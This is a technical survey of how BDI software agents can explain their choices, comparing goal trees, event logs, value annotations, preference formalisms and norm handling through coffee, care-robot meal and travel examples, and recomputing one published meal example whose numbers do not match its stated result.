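The main advantage of working from the raw plans is that they are what the agent ran. A goal tree is a separate description of the agent, so it can become outdated. If a programmer adds a condition to the kitchen plan and forgets to update the tree, the explanations will describe the agent as it was before the change. A log of events can also show when a belief changed, whereas B(N) only shows whether the agent held it at the time of the choice.

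The tree can hold information that the program lacks. It can record what each action achieves, which an explainer needs to say that Jo fetched a card in order to use the machine. It can also record whether the agent compared its options or took the first one that worked, and it shows how a small choice sits inside a larger one. *Ex-Plan* compares the plan the agent used with one alternative and acknowledges that this doesn't fully capture contrasts that involve higher-level choices. The tree seems the better representation for explaining preferences, provided that a program generates as much of it as possible from the agent's code. If someone writes the whole tree separately, it could drift from the code and make the explanations unfaithful.

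### Derived beliefs, repeating plans and changing libraries

Both approaches have difficulty with programs that do more than the coffee example. One difficulty is that an agent may derive a belief by a rule instead of storing it. A Jason programmer would probably write `staffCardAvailable` this way, as true whenever Jo has a card or a colleague can lend one. If the colleague goes home, the log records the loss of `colleagueAvailable` but may contain no event for `staffCardAvailable` becoming false. A search for the moment when the kitchen option became unavailable would then find nothing. *Ex-Plan* proposes logging changes in derived beliefs too, or inserting equivalent events afterwards. For the tree, saving the result of each condition check is enough, however the agent arrived at it. The answer "no staff card was available" would then be correct, although a user might reasonably want to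 hear about the colleague.

Plans that repeat are harder to fit into a tree. Several of the beer robot's plans end by posting the goal they started from, so that the robot keeps choosing its next step until the owner has a beer. In a tree, the choice node would contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, without end. Since a trace is always finite, one could draw just the copies the robot went through in a given run. Each copy would need its own names, because the definitions refer to the part of the trace before a given action, which is ambiguous if the robot moved towards the fridge four times. Winikoff's 2026 definition attaches a time to every explanatory factor, which would help to distinguish the rounds, but it leaves the times out of the formulas.

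A plan library may also change while the agent is running. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, consider robots built from replaceable modules, where swapping a module can require the agent to reconfigure its plans. *Ex-Plan* assumes that the library never changes after the agent has loaded its initial plans. To explain a choice, the tree method needs the tree as it was when the agent made that choice. If the agent learned about a second coffee shop on Tuesday, an explanation of Monday's coffee that used Tuesday's tree might wrongly report that the agent had preferred the first shop to the second. Logging changes to the library, as Yan and colleagues do, makes it possible to rebuild the earlier tree.

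### Storing the reasons as links

A goal tree leaves the connections between beliefs, desires and intentions implicit, and a procedure works them out when someone asks. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a vocabulary for storing these connections, with 22 classes and 71 kinds of relation. A belief can *motivate* a desire and *support* an intention. The intention *fulfils* the desire and *specifies* a plan, and the plan *addresses* a goal. Any of these can be stored with a justification and the period for which it was valid.

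Zuppiroli and colleagues' worked example starts with a 10:15 a.m. notification from a banking app that Ghadeh has requested $250. The notification triggers a process that generates the belief that she asked for the money. This belief motivates a desire to pay her, and the desire triggers the process that generates an intention to pay. Since the whole chain is stored as data, a user can query it directly. They designed the vocabulary around 18 such queries, including which beliefs motivated a given desire, what triggered a mental process and which mental states were valid at a specific time.

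The time periods improve on a bare goal tree, and different programs can share the vocabulary. The vocabulary can also work with a running agent. Zuppiroli and colleagues connect it to SEMAS, a platform whose rules each consist of a triggering belief, further conditions and a list of actions, much like an AgentSpeak plan.

However, a stored link's reliability depends on the process that wrote it. If the agent's interpreter adds a "motivates" link when a belief leads it to adopt a goal, the link is evidence of what happened. In one experiment, Zuppiroli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write the links for everyday tasks from a to-do list. The results were plausible and easy to inspect, but they described an imagined agent, so there was no actual choice for them to represent faithfully.

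The vocabulary also lets an agent hold two conflicting intentions. Zuppiroli and colleagues chose this to allow for agents that have not yet committed themselves, and they leave a separate reasoner to detect the conflict. Bratman would say that such an agent has desires but not yet intentions. For explaining choices, a more serious gap is that none of the 18 queries covers which options the agent rejected or what it preferred. The ontology could record that Jo believed the shop was open, wanted coffee and intended to buy it there, but not why Jo rejected getting it from the kitchen.

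## Representing valuings and how they settle a choice

When Ann is out and Jo's agent has both money and a staff card, the conditions in the goal tree allow it to use either the kitchen or the shop. Valuings represent the agent's preferences between such options separately from the conditions. If a programmer instead encoded a preference for the shop as a condition, by allowing the kitchen only when the agent has no money, the agent would explain a trip to the shop by falsely claiming that the kitchen was unavailable.

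### Annotations on the coffee options

Winikoff and colleagues annotate each option with the quality of the coffee, its cost and the distance from wherever Jo is:

| Option | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | bad | none | low from Ann's office, high from the shop |
| Ann's office | good | none | low from the kitchen, high from the shop |
| Shop | very good | high | high from the kitchen and from Ann's office |

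These value annotations describe the options, and a preference relation ranks the annotations for the agent's current situation. An explanation can include that ranking as a valuing. If V1, V2 and V3 annotate the kitchen, the office and the shop respectively, {V1, V2} ≺ V3 means that the agent prefers the shop to both of the others.

Sometimes the annotations nearly settle the choice. Ann's coffee is as cheap as the kitchen's and better, and the two machines are close together, so almost any agent would prefer her office to the kitchen. The shop's coffee is better than Ann's but costs more, and the annotations don't settle whether it is worth the price.

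### Strict orders and weighings

The simplest way to get a preference from the annotations is to rank the attributes and never let a lower one overrule a higher one. With quality first, cost second and distance third, the agent looks at cost only if two options tie on quality.

The result depends heavily on how finely the programmer grades quality. With the three grades in the table, the agent chooses the shop over Ann's office whatever the shop charges. If the programmer distinguishes only real coffee from coffee-like substances, the shop and Ann's office tie on quality, and the agent chooses the office because it is free. A strict order also can't reproduce Jo's behaviour before payday, because an agent that always puts quality first will never choose the kitchen while it can afford the shop.

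A weighing can change which option comes first even when the annotations stay the same. Suppose that bad, good and very good coffee are worth 0, 2 and 3 points, that a high price takes off w points, and that distance doesn't matter. The kitchen then scores 0, the office 2 and the shop 3 − w. Just after payday, w might be 0.5, so the shop comes first with 2.5 points. A week before payday, w might be 4, so the shop comes last with −1 and the office comes first.

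Winikoff and colleagues allow for agents that always choose by their most important attribute and for agents that let other attributes outweigh it. A programmer has to know which kind the agent is, because "the shop has the best coffee" is a complete explanation of the choice only for the first kind.

An agent can also represent preferences that depend on the situation without using points. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) uses an extended form of CP-nets, which are networks of preference statements that hold other things being equal, such as "when money is short, I prefer free coffee to expensive coffee". The agent reasons about these statements with the same Prolog-like engine that handles its beliefs, so the interpreter needs few changes. Basic CP-nets, though, can leave options unranked if each is better in some respect, as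 the kitchen and the shop are.

### Values, valuings and preferences

Three things are easy to confuse here, partly because they all concern what the agent cares about:

| | Coffee example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | caring about thrift | little, over a lifetime |
| Value annotation | "bad, free, nearby" | a new price, or Jo walking somewhere else |
| Valuing | preferring the kitchen to the shop today | payday |

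The published terms vary. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) uses "valuing" for an annotation such as "fast" or "medium cost", and "preference" for the comparison between options. Malle's definition of a valuing requires a positive or negative attitude, so it suits the comparison better, since "fast" only describes a trip until somebody likes or dislikes the speed.

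*Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* distinguishes procedural preferences, for doing one thing rather than another, from declarative preferences, for being in one state rather than another. The coffee annotations mix the two, because they cover both quality, which is a feature of the outcome, and distance, which is a feature of how the agent gets there.

A value determines the choice less directly than either. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes experiments that gave web agents built on language models a task with an explicit preference, with a general value such as frugality, or with neither. The experimenters chose values that several different actions could satisfy, because an agent has to interpret a value before it can act on it. "I care about thrift" also fits both the kitchen and Ann's office, so it can't explain why Jo's agent chose one over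 the other.

### Schwartz's theory of values

The agent frameworks take their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, people everywhere recognise ten basic values and differ in how they rank them. Schwartz (2022) describes values as standards that people use to judge actions, policies and other people. Values apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions or objects.

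Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour change, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement, which serve a person's own interests, lie opposite benevolence and universalism, which serve other people's. Hedonism sits between stimulation and achievement. Schwartz holds that people pursue conflicting values through different acts at different times.

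He also observes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when a decision would serve one value they cherish and harm another. This creates a small difficulty for explanations that cite values, because by Malle's test, Jo's liking for the shop's coffee can be a reason for going there while the hedonism behind it is only causal history. A program can avoid this difficulty by using its values directly in every choice.

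### Choosing a meal by the state of four values

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues designed such a program in *No Pizza for You* (2017). Their example is a much simplified care robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. They wanted one set of values to guide unrelated decisions consistently. For example, someone trying to lose weight may reasonably eat cake on a birthday, but concern for health still favours walking to the shop to buy it.

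The robot's main value is supporting its user. Below that, the value tree has three of Schwartz's broad groups (self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), then four concrete values: following the user's wishes, health, wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value leads to a goal the robot can act on, such as serving a cheap meal for the sake of the user's wealth.

Every value v has a target, T(v), and a current state, S(v), which measures how well satisfied the value is. Targets stay fixed. States change with what the robot does, and they decay if nothing promotes the value for a while, so a person who has gone without treats for a month has a growing need for one. Cranefield and colleagues leave the exact pattern of decay open. A value also has a salience, sal(v, g), which is its relevance to the current goal g. The robot chooses the course of action that minimises

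Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

where the sum runs over all the values and S(v) is the state that the course of action would produce.

The "max" means that a value above its target adds nothing to the total, so satisfying it further has no benefit. The square makes large shortfalls matter disproportionately. If sustainability is 80 points short, a gain of 10 points cuts the total by 1,500 (from 6,400 to 4,900). The same gain for wealth, if it is 20 points short, cuts the total by only 300.

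### Turning the tree into a constraint problem

The robot's goal tree has three sub-goals in sequence: choose a meal, prepare it and help the user eat it. The options are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company and pizza from a multinational that Cranefield and colleagues call "evil". A meal's effects are recorded at different points in the tree. Choosing pizza adds 20 to "desire", which stands for following the user's wishes, but the 5 points it takes off health appear only under eating it. If the robot settled each sub-goal separately, it would consider only the desire scores when choosing a meal, and would choose pizza every time.

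Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the whole tree into equations and conditions for a constraint solver, a program that finds the best solution within given restrictions:

1. Each node gets a variable for its total effect on the four values. If the programmer has annotated the node, the variable takes those numbers.
2. The total for a plan without an annotation is the sum of the totals for its sub-goals.
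3. Each goal gets a switch for every plan that could achieve it. Exactly one switch must be on, and the goal takes the total of that plan.
4. Turning a switch on also imposes the plan's condition and settings, such as "food = pizza". This prevents the robot from ordering pizza and then serving toast.

The solver also must account for the weather, which affects how the robot fetches local pizza. Walking adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, while driving adds 7 to sustainability only. With an even chance of good weather, the solver averages the two trips and subtracts the 5 health points for eating pizza, which gives −3 for health and 8.5 for sustainability.

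The full problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and a commercial solver solved it in about a quarter of a second. The robot then runs as an ordinary Jason program, except that each plan's context also tests whether the solver picked that plan. The test no longer applies if a plan fails and the robot has to recover, so Jason reverts to its usual way of choosing. An explanation of what the robot did after a failure should therefore not attribute that choice to the user's values.

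The robot's log must also include the value states at the time of each choice, because these states decay and the same calculation could favour a different meal an hour later.

### Checking the meal example

In one example that Cranefield and colleagues give with all its numbers, every value has a target of 100 and the same salience. The states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that the best choice is local pizza, which changes desire by 20, health by −3, wealth by −20 and sustainability by 8.5.

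The printed numbers do not give that result. For local pizza, the states become 130, 47, 60 and 28.5. Desire is above its target and adds nothing, and the other three are short by 53, 40 and 71.5. The squares of those shortfalls add up to 9,521.25. Setting every salience to 1, the four meals compare as follows:

| Meal | Change | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
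| Frozen meal | (10, 10, −7, 15) | 0 | 1,600 | 729 | 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | (5, −10, −1, 20) | 0 | 3,600 | 441 | 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | (20, −3, −20, 8.5) | 0 | 2,809 | 1,600 | 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| "Evil" pizza | (20, −5, −10, −5) | 0 | 3,025 | 900 | 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal scores much better than local pizza, which scores slightly worse than the starting position's 9,300. Different saliences wouldn't put pizza ahead. It beats the frozen meal only on desire, and that advantage doesn't count because desire is already above its target.

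The four states may have been printed in the wrong order, though this is only a guess. Of the 24 ways of assigning those numbers to the four values, only one makes local pizza the best choice: desire 20, health 80, wealth 110 and sustainability 50. Local pizza then scores 5,951.25 and the frozen meal 6,225. This would be a sensible example, because it describes a user who is well off and hasn't had a nice meal for a while.

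Cranefield and colleagues say that if wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, the "cost saving" makes the multinational's pizza the best choice. That pizza costs 10 points of wealth, compared with 20 for the local one and 7 for the frozen meal, so the saving can explain why the robot chose it over the local pizza but not why it chose it over the frozen meal. A user who asked about the frozen meal would need an explanation based on desire instead.

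None of this counts against the method. The mismatch is visible because every number is explicit, and anyone who doubts such a robot's explanation could check it the same way.

### Preferences written by the user

In the meal example, the programmer decides that pizza is worth 20 points of desire. In *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*, Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) instead let users of a holiday-booking agent write their own preferences before it starts. The programmer annotates each plan with its cost and its properties, such as the airline or type of accommodation. The system copies this information up the tree, so the plan for booking a hotel, for example, shows that it can lead to three or five stars. The user sees a summary of the available properties and does not need to know how the plans work.

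A user might enter these preferences:

- spend as little as possible on accommodation;
- fly rather than take the train;
- if the accommodation is a five-star hotel, fly with Jetstar.

In the formal language, the preference for flying becomes `transport.type = plane (0) ≻ transport.type = train (100)`. The numbers are penalties, so a plan that flies gets 0 and a plan that uses the train gets 100. The agent adds up each plan's penalties from all the preferences and tries the plan with the lowest total first. Users can make a preference less important by narrowing the gap between its numbers. With penalties of 50 and 75, a plan that misses the better outcome gets only 25 more points than one that achieves it.

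With the three preferences above, the agent booked a backpacker hostel and a flight with either airline. When Visser and colleagues made the hostel booking fail, it booked a three-star hotel. When that failed too, it booked a five-star hotel and flew with Jetstar. It booked accommodation before transport because the last preference made the choice of airline depend on the hotel.

Choices based on these preferences are easy to explain to the person who wrote them: "I booked the hostel because you asked me to spend as little as possible on accommodation". But the preferences don't show why the user wanted to spend so little. Visser and colleagues wonder whether such formulas capture a user's true preferences. A student and a rich business traveller might both like the most luxurious hotel, but the student asks for a hostel only because of the price. Wietske Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2011),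 in *Interest-Based Preference Reasoning*, argue that the underlying interests can explain such conditional preferences and make them unnecessary. An agent that knew the student's budget and taste for luxury would not need a separate rule for every price.

The system also doesn't check whether preferences contradict each other or whether satisfying one might prevent it from satisfying another. It could spend so much on the hotel the user asked for that no money remained for the flight. The constraint solver in the meal example can take such effects into account because it works on the whole tree at once, but it has to commit to a complete plan in advance, whereas Visser and colleagues' agent decides step by step as it learns what is available.

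### Where the numbers come from

Small differences in the annotations can change the outcome. Local pizza narrowly wins in the reordered meal example, but if the programmer had given it 17 points of desire instead of 20, its score would rise to 6,320.25 and the robot would serve the frozen meal. Nobody could say with confidence whether pizza is worth 17 points or 20. Cranefield and colleagues treat the saliences as given and do not describe how to measure them or the effects of each meal on a real user.

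A language model could make these estimates instead. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an agent that prompts a language model to compare the estimated value gains of several plans, given the agent's value preferences and internal state. The model must choose the plan that best balances value gain, cost and feasibility, and write a justification. This saves the programmer from scoring every meal, but no one can recompute the choice from a formula. The justification may be reasonable without describing what led the model to choose that plan.

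### Can one scale hold every value?

Adding up the shortfalls assumes that a point of health and a point of sustainability are comparable. The saliences act as exchange rates between them. If a programmer measured sustainability from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, its squared shortfall would shrink by a factor of 100, and sustainability would barely affect the robot's choice unless the programmer raised its salience to match. Some people would say that no amount of money makes up for a loss of health. The programmer can only approximate that view with this formula, by giving health a very large salience.

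In their work on norms, Winikoff and colleagues require only that an agent's preferences avoid circles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The preferences need not be numbers, share a common scale or rank every pair of options. An option is best if the agent prefers no other available option to it. If several options are best, the agent's ordinary selection rule picks one.

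This is more realistic about what people can compare, but it complicates explanation. In his 2026 rules for explaining a choice, Winikoff assumes that the agent valued the chosen option more than every other available option. That assumption fails when several options are best at once, so the agent has to record whether a preference or the default rule settled the choice.

### Whose values count?

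When a care robot weighs desire against health, it uses its programmers' estimate of what its user wants and needs, not food preferences of its own. "I preferred the frozen meal" is therefore misleading if the user takes it to describe the robot's own preference. "I chose it because your health score was low" would be more accurate and would let the user object that the score is wrong.

The user's wishes are also only one of four values in the meal example. The robot can refuse the user pizza because of the user's health and bank balance, a decision many adults would want to make for themselves. Visser and colleagues' agent avoids this problem to some extent because it aims only at what the user asked for, but it would not suit a user whose doctor has prescribed a diet.

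An agent that serves several people also has to separate facts about the options from attitudes to them. The cost of a meal is the same for everyone, but the 20 points of desire for pizza would be wrong for someone who hates cheese. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) makes this separation by giving each agent a value profile, which determines how that agent regards a proposition. Two agents can then agree that a meal contains cheese but disagree about whether that is good.

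### Norms as a further source of reasons

People also act as they do because of rules. Winikoff and colleagues define a norm as an explicit rule that an agent can break, usually with a penalty. In their example, an agent can travel to work by walking, driving, sharing a ride or taking the train. Train passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine.

Winikoff and colleagues turn the norm into a small goal tree with three options: break it, comply by buying a ticket, or do nothing because it doesn't apply. They annotate each option with its consequences and link the tree to the plan for taking the train. The agent can then weigh the fine and the ticket as it would any other costs. Without the new tree, it would treat the train as free and break the norm without accounting for it.

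In the example, a ticket costs 1, driving costs 2 and sharing a ride costs 3. Riding without a ticket costs 1.5, a rough estimate that combines the size of the fine with the chance of getting caught. The agent prefers faster options and, at equal speed, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it treats the train as equal in speed to a car. It also multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it feels about paying towards the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the agent treats the ticket as costing 0.5 and buys it, while a factor of 2 raises the cost to 2, so the agent risks the fine. If driving were cheaper than taking the train with or without a ticket, the agent would take the car.

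The method handles prohibitions on actions in much the same way, but prohibitions on states are harder. To obey "don't be on the train without a ticket", an agent would have to foresee which of its plans lead to that state, which ordinary BDI systems don't do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead forbidding the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket.

With the norm's tree, an agent could explain buying a ticket by its belief that it was a passenger and its valuing, a preference for paying for the ticket over risking the fine. This is clearer than treating "I had to" as a kind of desire, but it describes someone who calculates whether to obey. A person who buys a ticket simply because that is the rule has a different reason, which the factor for public spending captures only roughly.

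The annotation for riding without a ticket also lists a loss of reputation, but the preference rules in the example compare only speed, sustainability and cost. An agent that follows those rules could not truthfully say that it bought the ticket to protect its reputation.

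## Deriving the reasons for an action

A program with access to the goal tree, the trace and the agent's preferences has a record of nearly everything that led up to an action. For Jo's walk to the shop, that includes the goal of getting coffee, the money, Ann's absence, the staff card Jo could have used in the kitchen, and how Jo ranks the coffees. The program still needs a rule to decide which of these are reasons for the walk.

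### Harbers's templates

Maaike Harbers developed an early set of rules for virtual characters in training games, where a trainee may want to know why a simulated colleague ignored an order. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, give each character a goal tree much like Jo's. A sub-goal or action can have an adoption condition, which is something the character must believe before taking it up. To explain an action, the program reads off whatever stands at a fixed position relative to it:

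| Template | What it cites |
|---|---|
| G+1 | the goal directly above the action |
| G+2 | the goal two levels above |
| B+1 | the beliefs directly above the action |
| B+2 | the beliefs two levels above |
| Gnext | the goal or action that follows |

Harbers and her co-authors chose single items to keep explanations short, since a list of every goal and belief in a large tree would include many irrelevant ones. By default, they combine G+1 with B+1. If someone asks Jo's agent why it got coffee from Ann's office, the default explanation is "I wanted coffee, and Ann was in."

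They make an exception for an action that is one of several alternatives. If a cook cycles to the shop when he could have driven, the goal directly above that action is "go to the shop", and saying that he cycled there because he wanted to go there explains nothing. The program should instead use G+2, the goal two levels up, which here is buying ingredients. They also add Gnext when the action belongs to an unordered set and the goal above that set is one step in a sequence.

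In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three of these templates on an agent that cooks pancakes: the action's parent goal, the belief that enables the action, and the next goal or action. They concluded that explaining any action seemed to require at least one element besides its parent goal. For a choice between alternatives, they suggested giving the action's condition, its parent goal and that goal's condition.

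Even with these additions, no template covers the options the agent passed over. If Jo's agent gets coffee from the shop, the default answer is "I wanted coffee, and I had money." This answer leaves out Ann's absence and the preference for the shop over the kitchen, so someone who knows about the free machine in the kitchen would still wonder why the agent didn't use it.

The answers also depend on where the designer put each goal. Harbers and colleagues show that moving an action up or down a level can change the explanation without changing the agent's behaviour, because a different goal is now directly above the action. They also suggest adding beliefs that the character always holds, so that explanations can include them. This may help a trainee, but a belief that never affects what the agent does is hardly a reason for the action.

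### Collecting beliefs and preferences

The 2018 version of Winikoff's framework replaces the fixed positions with a function that works through the whole tree. Given the question "why did you do X?", it first checks whether X is in the trace. If not, it returns ⊥, meaning the question makes no sense. X can be a goal as well as an action, as in "why did you get shop coffee?", so the trace also needs an entry for each goal at the point where the agent started on it, which an explainer can add from the tree.

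If X did happen, the function starts at the root and applies these rules:

```
E(action A)         = pre(A)
E(Seq(G1, ..., Gn)) = E(Gi) for every relevant Gi
E(And(G1, ..., Gn)) = E(Gi) for every relevant Gi
E(Or(O1, ..., On))  = pref(Oi), plus E(Gi) for every relevant Gi

Gi is relevant if  n(Gi) ∩ T≺X ≠ ∅
```

At an action, the function collects the precondition, because the agent could not have performed the action without it. At a sequence or an unordered set, it collects the results from the children. At a choice, it does the same and adds `pref(Oi)`, which explains why the agent took option Oi.

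The last line stops the function from searching most of the tree. n(Gi) is the set of all names in the part of the tree that starts at Gi, and T≺X is the part of the trace before X. A child is relevant if n(Gi) and T≺X share at least one name, which means the agent had started on something inside that child before X. Anything it did after X can't have influenced X. To explain why Jo paid at the shop, the function visits `goto(shop)` but not `getCoffee(shop)`, and it skips the kitchen and office branches because nothing in them ran.

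Winikoff and colleagues make clear that the explanation of X includes X's own precondition, and the 2026 formula includes it explicitly. Taken literally, "before X" would exclude X and therefore its precondition.

Most of the explaining happens at the choices. Suppose the agent took option Oi at a choice node N. Using the beliefs it held just before N, the function computes:

```
pref(Oi) = {Ci}
         ∪ {¬Cj : j ≠ i and Cj did not hold}
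         ∪ {{Vj : j ≠ i and Cj held} ≺ Vi}
```

The first line adds the condition of the option the agent took. The second adds the failed condition of every closed option. The third adds that the agent preferred Vi to the value annotations of each other open option. If no other option was open, there is nothing to compare with Vi, and the framework defines the preference as ⊤, an explanation that carries no information.

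The three lines account for every option the agent didn't take, by its condition if it was closed or by a preference if it was open. If Ann had been in when Jo's agent chose the shop, the explanation would omit "Ann was out" and include a preference for the shop's coffee over both hers and the kitchen's.

A condition can fail to hold because the agent lacks information. If the agent has never checked whether Ann is in, its belief store doesn't contain the fact that she is, so the office option is closed and the second line yields "not AnnInOffice". Translating this as "Ann was out" would claim more than the agent knew. "I had no reason to think Ann was in" would be more careful.

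### Preparatory links

People often explain a step by what it makes possible. Someone who asks Jo why she went to the kitchen might be satisfied with "because I had to be there to use the machine". In the framework, this is called a link and written X ↦ A, where X is the step being explained and A is a later action. The framework needs a test for whether A depended on X.

The obvious test is whether the postcondition of X guarantees the precondition of A. This is too demanding. Fetching a pod gives Jo a pod, but to make coffee in the office Jo also has to be in the office, so the pod alone guarantees nothing. The 2018 version therefore reverses the test and checks whether A would be impossible *without* the result of X:

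¬post(X) → ¬pre(A)

Since preconditions and postconditions are plain lists of facts, this amounts to checking that everything in post(X) also appears in pre(A). The full definition is:

```
X ↦ A  if  A can come after X, but X cannot come after A,
           post(X) ≠ ∅, and post(X) ⊆ pre(A)
```

`getPod` passes because its postcondition, {havePod}, is contained in the precondition for making coffee in the office, {havePod, at(office)}. The set post(X) must not be empty, because the empty set is contained in every set, and an action with no recorded effect would otherwise count as preparation for every action after it.

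This test uses the tree rather than the trace, so the later action need not have happened. If Jo walks to Ann's office and finds her gone, Jo can still explain the walk by saying that the plan was to make coffee there.

Links can also hold between goals. The framework derives a goal's preconditions and postconditions from those of its children. For example, both ways of getting a staff card leave Jo holding one, so the goal `getStaffCard` is preparation for using the kitchen machine. The 2021 version adds chains of links, so if Jo had to withdraw cash to pay, and had to pay to get the coffee, withdrawing the cash would count as preparation for getting the coffee.

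However, Winikoff and colleagues also word the ordering condition more strictly in that version, requiring that if the later action occurs, the earlier one must have come before it. Read literally, this rules out a link from `getOwnCard` to the kitchen machine, because Jo could have borrowed a colleague's card instead. It still allows the link from `getStaffCard`, since Jo always needs a card of some kind.

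### Desires

The agent's desires are the goals above X in the tree, but the function leaves out those that are choices. The argument is the same as for Harbers's cyclist. If Jo fetches their own card, the goal directly above is getting a staff card, which is vaguer than what Jo did. The next goal up, getting coffee from the kitchen, tells the listener what the card is for. The complete explanation combines all three parts:

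```
ℰ(X) = E(root)
     ∪ {X ↦ A       : there is a link from X to A}
     ∪ {Desire(N)   : N is above X and N is not a choice}
```

As a side effect, the explanation never includes the plain desire for coffee, because `getCoffee` is a choice. This is harmless if the options have informative names. In AgentSpeak, though, the three plans for getting coffee all have the trigger `+!getCoffee`, and the programmer doesn't have to name them individually. If the shop plan were labelled "plan 3" in the tree, the explanation would include "I wanted to do plan 3" and omit the only goal a listener could understand.

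The framework was presented as a strict generalisation of Harbers's templates, meaning that it would produce every reason the templates do. It comes close but misses some. A typical answer from the templates is "I wanted coffee, and Ann was in", and the function filters out "I wanted coffee". Gnext also cites the next step even when the present one does not make it possible, whereas a link requires a matching postcondition.

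### "Why did you go to the shop?"

Suppose Jo has money and a staff card, Ann is out, and Jo starts near the shop and far from the kitchen. The agent chooses the shop, and someone asks why it did `goto(shop)`.

The action is in the trace, so the function starts at the root, `getCoffee`, which is a choice. The agent took the shop option, whose condition is `haveMoney`. The office option was unavailable because the agent did not believe that Ann was in. The kitchen option was available, so the function includes its annotation in a preference. In the shop branch, the function considers only `goto(shop)`, which has no precondition, and ignores paying and getting the coffee because they came later.

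The postcondition of `goto(shop)` is {at(shop)}, which is also the precondition of `getCoffee(shop)`, so there is a link between them. There is none to `pay(shop)`, which requires only money. Of the two goals above the action, `getShopCoffee` is a sequence and stays, while `getCoffee` is a choice and drops out. The complete set has five factors:

| Factor | In words |
|---|---|
| `haveMoney` | I had money |
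| `¬AnnInOffice` | Ann was out |
| {(bad, none, high)} ≺ (veryGood, high, low) | I preferred very good, expensive coffee nearby to bad, free coffee far away |
| `goto(shop)` ↦ `getCoffee(shop)` | I had to be at the shop to get coffee there |
| Desire: `getShopCoffee` | I wanted coffee from the shop |

The set doesn't include the staff card, although the card is why the kitchen was available. The agent compared the kitchen with the shop, so a listener can infer that the kitchen was available.

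Some factors are more informative to a listener than others. Most people who saw Jo walk to a coffee shop would guess "I wanted coffee from the shop" and "I had to be at the shop to get coffee there." The other three explain why Jo went there and not somewhere closer to work. The function doesn't rank the factors or test whether the agent would have acted differently without any one of them.

### When an earlier option failed

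In the earlier run, Jo's agent walks to Ann's office, finds that she has left and goes to the shop instead. The explanation "I preferred the shop's coffee to Ann's" would be false, since the agent tried to get Ann's coffee first.

To prevent this, the framework stays out of failed branches when it collects reasons, and it changes the rule for choices:

```
pref(Oi) = {Ci}
         ∪ {¬Cj : j ≠ i, Gj is untried and Cj did not hold}
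         ∪ {{Vj : j ≠ i, Gj is untried and Cj held} ≺ Vi}
         ∪ {Tried(Gj) : j ≠ i and Gj failed}
```

The answer to "why did you get coffee from the shop?" then has three factors: the agent had money, it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, and it had tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's office. The answer includes no desire, because the only goal above `getShopCoffee` is a choice. An answer about `goto(shop)` would include the desire for shop coffee and the link to getting it, as before.

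The preference has changed since the first example. Jo is now in Ann's office, so the kitchen's annotation is (bad, none, low) and the shop's is (veryGood, high, high). The agent still prefers the shop, but now accepts a longer walk as well as a higher price.

In this version, the answer no longer includes "Ann was out", because the agent has now tried the office option. The listener learns that the attempt failed but would have to ask another question to find out why. A person would probably mention the reason, and the information is available, since `getPod` required Ann to be in and the agent had found that she wasn't.

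The framework also keeps only one set of beliefs, B(N), for each node, but after a failure the agent chooses at `getCoffee` a second time. Suppose Jo had been counting on a colleague's card to use the kitchen, and the colleague went home while Jo was walking to Ann's office. Using the beliefs from the first choice, the function would report that Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen, when in fact Jo could no longer use the kitchen. The explainer needs a separate set of beliefs for each time the agent chooses.

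### The 2026 version and the staff card

In 2026 Winikoff restated the definition as a set with just three kinds of factor, marked D for desires, B for beliefs and V for valuings. At each choice above X, let K be the option the agent took and M any other option. Leaving aside the changes for contrastive questions, the definition is roughly:

```
E(X) = {D:N         : N is above X and is not a choice}
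     ∪ {B:filter(A) : A is X or an action done before X}
     ∪ {B:cond(N)   : N is X or is above X}
     ∪ {B:¬cond(M)  : M was closed}
     ∪ {V:M < K     : M was open}
```

The last two lines apply in full only at `one` nodes, where the agent can pick any open option. At a `sone` node, where the agent takes the first option that works, the function adds the failed conditions of the earlier options but no valuings. At an `xone` node, it adds neither failed conditions nor valuings.

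Suppose the agent fetches its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Winikoff's answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| D: `getKitchenCoffee` | the nearest goal above that is not a choice |
| B: `ownCard` | the condition for using one's own card, and also the action's precondition |
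| B: `staffCardAvailable` | the condition of the kitchen option |
| B: `¬AnnInOffice` | the office option was closed |
| V: `getOthersCard` < `getOwnCard` | borrowing a card was possible |
| V: `getShopCoffee` < `getKitchenCoffee` | going to the shop was possible |

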